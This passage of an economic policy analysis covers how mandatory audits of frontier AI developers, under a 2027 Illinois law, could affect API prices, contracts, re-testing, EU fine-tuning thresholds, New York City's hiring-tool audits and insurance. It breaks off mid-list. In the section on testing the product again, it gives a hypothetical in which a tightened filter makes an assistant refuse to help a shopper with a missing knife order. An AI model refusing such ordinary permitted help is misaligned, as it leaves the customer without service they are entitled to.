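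A rule can raise the price of access even if following it costs the developer nothing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an established developer that sells to one deploying firm over two periods and faces a cheap rival in the second. The developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much it publishes that makes its model easier to adapt. The deploying firm learns to work with the model by using it, which makes staying cheaper, but some of what the developer publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

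If learning has a strong effect, the developer charges the low fee at first, to encourage use and keep the customer later. A law that requires full openness can lead the developer to expect to lose the customer anyway, so it charges the high fee from the start. In one of the paper's numerical settings, with a strong learning effect (0.25 on the paper's scale), the first-period fee rises fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deploying firm does 39 per cent less adaptation work. In the second period the firm does 9 per cent more, because the rival's model has become easier to adapt. A small government subsidy for each use can similarly lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

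Fees in the economic model can take only two values, so the size of the jump between them is an assumption. Publishing an audit summary does little to help anyone adapt an AI model, so it does not count as openness in this sense. A fixed audit cost would lower the developer's profit by the same amount under every strategy, so it would not change the fee the developer chooses to charge, as in Cournot's model.

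### What API prices did in 2026

The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so no one can yet measure their effect on API prices. But existing prices offer a rough test of whether prices depend more on competition and the cost of serving customers than on fixed costs. Developers such as Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on research and development in 2026. If they had passed such fixed costs directly on to customers, API prices should have been rising.

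Prices for model access mostly fell. The table gives them in dollars per million input and output tokens. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from a timeline by the data scientist Max Woolf in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), and the Google figures come from *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model line | Earlier price (input / output) | Later price (input / output) |
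|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 in June | $0.10 / $0.50 in September |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 in June | $2 / $10 in September |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 in July | $4 / $20 in September |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 until 30 November | $4 / $20 from 1 December |

Anthropic said Opus 5.5 was priced lower because serving it takes less computing, which reduces marginal cost. Competition seems to have mattered at least as much. In July, when OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 per cent, it published a chart comparing quality with cost per task. Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have compared poorly on that chart with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic announced cheaper models on the same day.

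Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to audits, as Google's increase shows. Google had listed its first rates for Argon as introductory, with an end date. Anthropic planned a similar rise for its Sonnet 5 model on 1 September but cancelled it, according to oaoage's log of price changes, *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026). The log also lists a doubling of Google's prices for two cheaper models on 1 January 2027, the day the Illinois Act takes effect. A customer could easily blame the Act, although the first audits are still a year away.

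Developers charge by use for some special requirements. According to oaoage, customers that want Anthropic to process their requests only in the United States pay 1.1 times the normal price for its newer models. Google charges 10 per cent more for Argon on its cloud service if the customer doesn't use the global connection. These surcharges are consistent with developers adding per-request costs to the price of each request. But the companies may charge more because customers with such requirements are willing to pay it, and neither has published what the restriction costs it.

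The average price per token on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, fell by 83 per cent between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Over the same period, the number of paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold. The average is weighted by use, so it also falls when customers move to cheaper models, and the typical model's price probably fell by less. The figures leave out subscriptions and purchases directly from developers.

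OpenRouter also publishes a measure of price elasticity, which is how strongly use responds to price. This elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At 1.2, a 1 per cent increase in price would reduce use by about 1.2 per cent, so spending would fall slightly. That would discourage a developer from raising prices to pay an auditor. However, the measure covers a whole marketplace in which models were also getting better. A developer that raised its price alone would probably see a larger drop in use.

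The autumn figures fit the theory less well. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price fell by 39 per cent between October and November, while the cost of renting AI chips rose. Higher chip costs should push prices up, but more efficient models, stronger competition or a shift to cheaper models could each have outweighed them. The data can't separate these effects or show how much further prices might have fallen if fixed costs had been lower.

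Small cost increases may never change list prices. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the prices of 421 paid models daily for 90 days and counted 732 changes. Only 6 per cent of closed models, which customers can get only from their developer, changed price. Almost half of the open-weight models did, accounting for 97 per cent of the changes. The median change was 21 per cent. Developers of closed models more often set a new price when they release a new model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September, and an audit fee would be a tiny factor in that decision.

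Not every open-weight model is getting steadily cheaper. According to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), there were 129 price cuts and 123 rises across the marketplace that month, and about half of these changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days.

### Cheap open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what any developer can charge, whether to recover an audit fee or increase profit. Any company with suitable hardware can host the same model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Prices already varied widely in July, when ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), citing Fortune, compared the price of about 750,000 words of output: $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and about 87 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

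A customer that moved from Fable to V4-Pro would save $49.13. If an audit raised Fable's price by 1 per cent, the saving would be $49.63. Few customers that had stayed with Fable for its quality would leave over another 50 cents, although an undecided customer might. Existing price differences are therefore a much stronger reason to leave an audited developer than the audit would be.

Some American companies have already moved part of their work to Chinese models. Ruwitch (2026), in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, reported in July that start-ups were doing this to cut costs. In November two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into the practice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes adoption to low cost, the freedom to customise and performance close to that of the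 best American models. It found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese models at the price buyers wanted. The committees' Republican chairs regard the trend as a security threat and want government support for American alternatives, but their account of what companies use draws on documents and briefings from those companies.

Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese AI models but have paid Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

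Under the Illinois Act, a company as large as Alibaba could need an auditor if it trained a model above the computing threshold, but it does not bill Airbnb, so it could not pass the cost on that way. The state might also struggle to enforce the audit requirement against a foreign developer whose model is already running on an American company's servers. If customers switched from an audited developer's model to one like this, the audit law would cover less of their AI use.

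Customers can use different models for different parts of a job. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with the work divided between its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and IANS reports that this became public only after an outside developer identified the base model. A customer can therefore use an American developer's model less without knowing that a Chinese model now does part of the work.

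The ease of switching varies even within one company. DoorDash told the committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other uses almost at once. A developer can lose business over even a modest price rise when switching is that easy, but has more room to raise its price when a firm has spent months adapting to one model, as in the model by Xu and colleagues.

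Cheap models also put less pressure on prices where customers need the best performance or distrust the alternatives. Kulp (2026) found in August that many large companies were experimenting with open-weight models, but that these models were still far from the norm (*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). That gap could matter for difficult coding, though it may not for simpler tasks such as summarising support calls.

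The low prices of Chinese models may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but it may have to pay for the next one. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. Customers in those fields would then have fewer cheap alternatives, so American developers could more easily raise prices for them.

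## What changes for deploying firms besides price

An audit law could raise costs for the company that makes the customer-service assistant even if its API price in 2028 is the same as it is now. Its contract might require it to keep more records, or it might have to retest its product after a change to the model. Nobody can observe such effects under the Illinois Act yet. The closest evidence comes from the EU's rules for developers, product delays in Europe, and New York City, which has required employers to audit their hiring software since July 2023.

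### Contract terms

Developers restricted what customers could do with their models before any law required an audit. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, if a consumer product gives advice in fields such as law, health care and insurance, a qualified professional must review the advice before the consumer receives it, and the firm must disclose that it uses AI.

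Such terms can cost a deploying firm far more than the API does. Suppose an insurer's assistant drafts advice about claims, and a professional who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each draft. Each check costs $5, while a draft that uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about two cents at the September price of Anthropic's Opus model. An assistant that only tells shoppers where their parcels are would not need the check.

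The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to prohibit uses that infringe copyright, either in their terms of service or in the model's documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, a firm that builds on a model can ask for its documentation, which the developer normally has 14 days to supply. The documentation covers the licence, the intended uses, the software and hardware the model needs, and the type and source of its training data.

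Stricter terms on incidents and records are a prediction, but developers have good reasons to want them. Under the code, they have two days to report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure. They must also track violations of their usage restrictions and reassess a model's risks if the way it fits into other products changes substantially. A developer depends on its customers for much of this information, so it may require them to report accidents quickly and describe what they have built.

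An Illinois audit could add to the pressure to keep logs. If a developer's safety framework promises to cut off customers who misuse a model, the auditor will want to see cases in which it did so, and the developer may need customers' logs to document them. Storing the assistant's logs is cheap, but they contain shoppers' names, addresses and complaints, which the software company would have to protect for as long as it kept them.

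A developer can't transfer its duty to hire an auditor, but its contract can ask customers to cover its losses if their use of the model leads to a lawsuit. A large deploying firm might negotiate to remove that clause, while a small one usually has to accept the standard contract or choose another supplier.

### Late and withheld models

Most of a frontier developer's customers lose little from a delay that costs the developer tens of millions of dollars a week, because they can keep using the old model. If a new model would cut the software company's yearly API bill of $200,000 by 20 per cent, each week of delay costs the company about $770 in lost savings. It loses more if the new model would have let it sell a service that the old one can't support, or if its competitors already have the new model, as happens when a developer withholds a model from one region.

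European customers have waited for several AI products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe when the same regulator asked it to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. That month Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.

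Those were consumer products, but Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, affected deploying firms directly. It gave companies based in the EU no right to use the versions that work with images, but it let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. A software company in Berlin therefore could not build on these versions, while a competitor in Boston could, and could sell the result to shops in Berlin. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for the restriction, and its main dispute with regulators at the time was over personal data.

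Audits did not cause any of these delays. All four began before 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and the companies or regulators cited privacy or competition law. The companies' explanations deserve some doubt, since Apple and Meta were campaigning against the rules they blamed.

Outside evaluation could delay future European launches, because the code's signatories must finish their risk assessment first. They must also finalise their safety framework at least two weeks before launch. The deadline for the written report is looser. The report is due before release according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, but at release or shortly afterwards according to *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief from the think tank Interface (Soder and Prović, 2025). Because the code exempts models from outside evaluation if they are as safe as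 one already assessed, a deploying firm is most likely to wait when a model is riskier than its predecessors and the evaluator starts late.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act. A developer with few customers left on one of these models may retire it instead, and those customers would have to switch to another model.

A government order could remove a model much more suddenly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order prompted by an outside assessor's warning could last 45 days. If the software company earned $1.2 million a year and had no other model to use, it could lose up to $148,000 in revenue over that time. A deploying firm can protect itself by keeping a second model ready and testing its product on it in advance.

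### Testing the product again

A deploying firm can't assume that its product will behave the same way after the model changes. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's filter lets through too many requests about weapons, and the developer tightens it. A customer service assistant built on the model might then refuse to help a shopper whose kitchen knives have not arrived. The deploying firm has to find such failures before customers do and rewrite its instructions to the model.

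The work might cost as follows, with invented quantities and wages:

1. Staff replay 600 past conversations and spend five minutes checking each new answer. That takes 50 hours, which cost $3,000 at $60 an hour.
2. An engineer spends 80 hours correcting the faults they find, at $100 an hour, for another $8,000.
3. The total is $11,000 for one change of model.

This is more than five times the $2,000 that the same company would pay in a year if a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold passed on the full cost of a $5 million audit programme. One extra round of testing could easily matter more to a deploying firm than the audit's effect on API prices.

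Firms that deploy models would have to do most of their re-testing even without audits. Developers release major models several times a year, and Anthropic promises in its documentation as little as 60 days' notice before it retires one. An audit adds re-testing only when it leads to a change the developer would not otherwise have made, or would have combined with its next release. Audits could reduce re-testing if they made developers record changes more carefully, because a customer that knows what changed in a model can test the affected parts of its product first.

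### When fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a deploying firm that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on its own examples, can become the legal provider of a new general-purpose model if it does enough of this training. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

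Suppose the software company downloads a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on 500,000 old support conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The figures in the table are for a rented chip assumed to perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour.

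| | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Fine-tuning on support conversations | 500 million | 2.1 × 10^20 | 146 | $290 |

The company's fine-tuning uses a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. To become a provider, it would have to spend almost $3 million on chips, nearly three times its total yearly costs.

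Developers of closed models often don't publish how much computing they used. If a firm can't find or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the level at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose or has systemic risk. That is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. The software company would still use only about 1/160 of the lower figure.

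A firm that crosses the threshold mainly has to document its own changes and the data it added, not the whole original model. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the firm also takes on the safety and security duties, including evaluating the modified model and notifying the Commission. Companies that specialise in AI are the most likely to cross the threshold. Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from Moonshot, does much heavier training than a company that teaches an assistant how shops handle returns.

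American laws use an absolute threshold, which leaves a different uncertainty. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its limit of 10^26 operations, but it doesn't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the original training. If the model were large enough, this could matter to a company like Airbnb, which runs customised models and has revenue well above $500 million.

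A firm can also become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act without training a model, by adapting a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose such as choosing between job applicants. Its obligations then depend on how it uses the model, as they do under New York City's law on hiring tools.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes the audit on the deploying firm. If an employer in the city uses software to screen candidates for a job or promotion, an independent auditor must check the software for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the software on them.

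The auditor compares how the tool treats people of each sex and racial group. If it advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a convention called the four-fifths rule. The city requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

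The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore rent the same software and only one would need an audit.

The advertised fees are low. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) puts the usual starting price for one tool at $1,500 to $2,000 and complex work by large firms in the low to middle five figures. Langley's own company charges $1,950, and SOMA, another seller, advertises a 21-day audit for $9,000. Independent data on what employers have paid would be better evidence than these sellers' figures. The fine for a violation can reach $1,500 a day, so an audit at the low end costs about as much as the maximum fine for a day and a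 third.

The employer's own work on an audit may cost more than the auditor's fee. Victoria Lipnic, a partner at a firm that does these audits, said in Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023) that getting the right data could take a couple of weeks or longer. Many employers don't record applicants' race and sex, so they may have to use test data instead.

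The law also holds the employer responsible for errors in the audit, even though most employers rent the software from a vendor. The vendor may hire the auditor if the employer contributes its data. Shea Brown, who runs an auditing firm, told CFO (2023) that smaller companies should push the requirements onto vendors because they have too little data for a real audit. Part of the cost can therefore shift from employers to vendors, whereas the cost of a model audit shifts from developers to the firms that deploy their models.

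### How employers responded

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to employers, and ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

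The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. An outsider can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is also weak evidence about employers of, for instance, warehouse workers.

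Legal risk may deter employers more than the audit fee does. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Employers with bad results may be keeping them private, although the published reports alone can't prove that.

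*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search, which found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one. The paper also found that missing data could conceal a low ratio. In an invented example, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.74.

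Some employers may avoid the law by not using the software. In 2023 Eli Freedberg, a lawyer for employers, told Bloomberg Government that many companies might consider pausing their AI tools. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), an executive at the hiring software company Paradox.ai worried that some clients would eventually reject AI altogether. Both predictions came from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Wright and colleagues confirmed one case, an employer that used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

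Officials later found that the city had enforced the law badly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

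The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale predicted more aggressive enforcement. Its *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) cites the department's larger budget, its new research division and a commissioner who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their hiring tools and customer-service chatbots, and notes that the city has proposed a rule on AI chatbots. Law firms gain business from such warnings, but the department does have more money and staff.

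Illinois should find it easier than New York City to identify which firms must get an audit, because its law covers only a few very large developers and they must file yearly disclosures. In New York City, an employer can decide privately that the city's law doesn't apply to it. The city's experience is therefore a better guide to what would happen if a state required audits of thousands of deploying firms.

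### Why a model audit does not cover the application

An audit of the model behind a hiring tool or a customer-service assistant does not cover anything the deploying firm has added. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that these additions can change one another's effects. They call it a *cascade* when the output of one component alters what the next component does.

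Their example is a mental health chatbot that a company offers its employees:

1. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed.
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late.
3. A separate AI service reads all this and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
4. The chatbot's language model receives a crisis plan and writes a reply to match.
5. The company files a formal report about someone who may only have had a bad day.

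The language model followed the plan it received. An auditor who tested only the model might find nothing wrong, since the mistake came from combining private messages with an oversensitive classifier. The classifier might also pass a separate test on ordinary messages.

The same thing could happen with the customer-service assistant. The model may answer accurately when an auditor gives it the right refund policy. But the shop's database may supply last year's policy, and the software company may have instructed the model to sound confident and keep its answers short. A shopper then receives a firm promise of a refund the shop no longer offers. Neither the developer nor its auditor would normally see the database or the instructions.

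Testing the finished product from the outside would reveal the false promise but not its cause. To find the cause, the software company needs records of what each component received and produced, including components that other firms control. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make this harder, because an agent can choose different tools each time it runs. Their paper is an argument with worked illustrations and does not measure how often cascades cause harm, so it can't show how much a deploying firm should spend looking for them.

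Even an audit of the application can miss how a firm uses it. For tools that score candidates, Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52 per cent of the men and 48 per cent of the women score above it. The impact ratio is a reassuring 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that includes 13 per cent of the men and 7 per cent of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

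Gerchick and colleagues list such unrepresentative measures among the main weaknesses of the New York audits. They add that hiring usually involves several tools and human decisions, so checking one tool is incomplete. The law leaves much of this to the auditor's discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that it doesn't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

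A deploying firm can't do the developer's audit either. The software company can check whether its assistant gives correct refunds, but it can't find out whether the developer skipped a safety test or ignored a bad result before releasing the model.

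## What deploying firms save when a model has been audited

Before a firm builds on a developer's model, its staff may send the developer a security questionnaire, have a lawyer read the developer's safety framework and spend some days trying to make the model misbehave. Other customers do similar work on the same model. An independent auditor with far better access could do part of this work once, and every customer could use the result.

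### One audit in place of many checks

Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers and an audit lets each of them avoid $20,000 of checking. Together they save $20 million, so if the audit costs $5 million, the economy as a whole is $15 million better off. At that price, the audit breaks even when each customer avoids $5,000 of checking. If each avoids only $3,000, the audit costs $2 million more than it saves.

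The table varies the assumptions. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Assumption | Average saving per customer | Total saving | Total minus the $5 million audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer avoids $20,000 of checks | $20,000 | $20 million | $15 million |
| Each also spends $1,000 reading the report | $19,000 | $19 million | $14 million |
| The findings hold for one model only, and a new one arrives every 110 days | $6,000 | $6 million | $1 million |
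| Every customer avoids $3,000 of checks | $3,000 | $3 million | −$2 million |
| Only 100 large customers check models at all | $2,000 | $2 million | −$3 million |

The last row may be the most realistic for a developer with many small customers. The company that makes the customer-service assistant has total costs of $1 million a year and probably never spent $20,000 on checking its model, so an audit wouldn't save it that sum. The company would learn more about the model, which has some value, but its costs would not fall.

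A cheaper audit breaks even with smaller savings. A basic audit costing $600,000, the top of the guessed range, would break even if it saved $600 per customer, but it would also replace fewer checks.

Deploying firms still have reasons to check a model after an audit. In Illinois they will see a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so a bank that wants to know how the developer protects its servers may find that passage blacked out. The Illinois audit also covers only whether the developer followed its framework for catastrophic risks, so the maker of a shopping assistant would still have to test how often the model invents a refund policy.

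Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. That would stop customers from relying on an old result, but they would then have to run their own tests again.

In this calculation, the developer pays for the audit and its customers receive the savings. If the developer can't charge for those savings, it has too little reason to buy as thorough an audit as its customers would like. This is an economic argument for making audits compulsory.

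### The claimed benefits and the evidence for them

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make due diligence cheaper for deploying firms, especially those without their own AI specialists. They also expect audited developers, and the firms that build on their models, to win more contracts from governments and regulated industries. They argue that without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less.

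Nobody yet knows what a court would count as reasonable care in deploying a frontier model. The legal argument for choosing an audited model is that the firm could show it relied on a recognised, independent assessment. But the audit report could also hurt the firm if it described a weakness and the firm deployed the model anyway, because an injured customer's lawyer would probably quote it.

Finally, they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

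| Claimed benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cheaper due diligence | Indirect, from studies of bank lending, with mixed results |
| Advantage in procurement | Comparison with other industries |
| Less legal exposure | Argument only |
| Better insurance terms | A few policies that depend on tests of a particular AI product |

Brundage and colleagues argue for these benefits but don't measure them. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, and two work at the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Those employers would gain from wider auditing, which is a reason to want figures from somebody else even if the arguments are right.

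The procurement claim also applies more to voluntary audits than to compulsory ones. If every large developer must be audited, a government buyer can't choose between them by asking who has had an audit. It would have to compare what the auditors found, and the reports may differ in scope and in how much the developers redacted.

### What lenders do with audited accounts

Bank lending is a useful comparison because researchers have measured how audits affect it. A bank that lends to a private company relies on what the company reports about itself, much as a deploying firm relies on what a developer reports. Private companies in the United States can generally choose whether to have their accounts audited, so researchers can compare audited companies with unaudited ones.

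In his 2010 dissertation, *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, which became a journal article in 2011, Minnis used 26,005 yearly records of private American firms from 2001 to 2008. About a quarter came with a full audit. For the rest, an outside accountant had compiled or reviewed the accounts, which gives a lender much less assurance. Minnis estimated each firm's interest rate by dividing its interest expense by its average debt. He modelled the choice of an audit and the interest rate together to allow for differences between firms that choose audits and those that don't.

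Audited firms paid interest rates 0.64 percentage points lower, which saves $6,400 a year on a $1 million debt. Their reported profits also predicted the next year's cash flow better, and lenders gave audited figures more weight when setting rates. The rate reduction was larger for small firms, which tend to have weaker accounting departments.

Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, gives the effect of a financial statement audit on a firm's interest rate as 69 basis points (0.69 percentage points), but doubts that Minnis's method isolated it. To separate the effect of an audit from the kind of firm that buys one, Minnis needed something that influences whether a firm buys an audit but has no other connection with its interest rate. He used the share of firms with audits in each state, which ran from 8.1 to 38.5 per cent. That range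 seems too wide for differences in accounting rules to explain. It may partly reflect the state's economy or its banks, which could affect interest rates directly.

The data also left out the type of loan, the collateral and the owner's credit history. In a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses, Cassar found that fixed-rate loans had interest rates 1.45 percentage points higher than floating-rate loans, a difference more than twice the effect that Minnis attributed to audits. In the same survey, the link between audits and interest rates was no longer statistically significant once Cassar accounted for firm size.

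Cassar also points out that an audit can change the calculated interest rate without changing the loan. If a firm pays $70,000 of interest on $1 million of recorded debt, its calculated rate is 7 per cent. If an auditor then finds another $100,000 of debt that the firm had left off its books, the same interest payment gives a rate of 6.36 per cent, which is 0.64 points lower.

Other studies found different results. Cassar describes Korean research that found firms paid less for their debt after switching from unaudited to audited accounts, and American research that found no link. Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, studied 7,420 small private firms between 2006 and 2022 and found that those with voluntary audits had borrowing costs about 1.7 percentage points higher. They conclude that risky firms buy audits because they would otherwise struggle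 to borrow.

The lending studies make it plausible that AI customers use independent checks and sometimes reward developers that have them, but we can't use these studies to estimate the savings. A financial auditor examines the same accounts that a lender uses to judge whether a borrower can repay, so the audit covers much of what the lender needs to know. An audit of a developer's safety framework covers less of what the developer's customers need to know.

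### When everyone has to have an audit

Outsiders can learn what the auditor found from any audit, but only a voluntary audit also shows them that the company was willing to be audited. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, separated these two effects by studying private companies in the United Kingdom after audits there stopped being compulsory. Companies that kept their auditors received no more assurance than before, but their credit ratings rose because they had now shown that they wanted an audit. Companies that dropped their audits had their ratings cut.

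Part of the benefit found in studies of voluntary audits may come from the firm's choice to be audited, and a law that requires audits of everyone removes that part. When Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access in 2026, customers could reasonably take the invitation as a good sign, but they could not draw the same conclusion from an audit that Illinois required Anthropic to buy. A developer that wanted to stand out would have to go beyond the law, perhaps by publishing more of the report or buying a higher assurance level.

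The bias can also run the other way. If risky firms are the ones that choose audits, as Ichev and colleagues found, a simple comparison of audited and unaudited firms makes audits look less useful than they are. A mandate also reaches developers that would never have volunteered, and auditors may find the most problems there. We can't tell from the lending studies which effect would be larger for AI.

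### What AI insurers ask for

Many business insurance policies were written before generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that American insurers can now add to liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. In July it was unclear how many insurers would use them.

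*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers had filed for AI exclusions that year by September, and that state commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to remove AI from existing policies. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers that most of their clients had not checked whether their policies still covered AI.

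The insurers that do sell AI cover mostly ask about the product and the firm that runs it:

- Beazley's underwriters ask a structured set of questions about how the applicant governs its use of AI, and make the answers a condition of cover.
- Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, after evaluating the tool itself.
- ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy backed by AIUC-1, a certification standard from AIUC. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

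LRQA, which sells AI assessments, says that companies certified under AIUC-1 undergo quarterly simulations and an audit of their policies and controls.

The Institute for Law and AI notes that cyber insurers assess a company's security at length before accepting it as a client. An AI insurer could get some of the information it needs from an audit of the underlying model, but not information about the product. Allen reports that underwriters can't independently verify how a policyholder uses AI, and a developer's auditor doesn't examine that either.

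Insurers also worry that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. An audit might make such a fault less likely, but if one occurred, the claims would still arrive together. That worry helps explain why AI policies usually pay out no more than $25 million to $50 million.

For a small firm, an audit might matter more for getting insurance at all than for getting a discount. Allen cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for explicit generative AI cover. If audits made that cover available, deploying firms might spend more on insurance than they do now but carry less risk themselves.

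### When customers can't act on a finding

A customer gains little from learning about a fault if it can't leave the developer or get compensation. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, build an economic model of this problem with a vendor, a deploying firm and a regulator:

1. The vendor chooses how open its system is to inspection (t) and how much it does to prevent harm (e).
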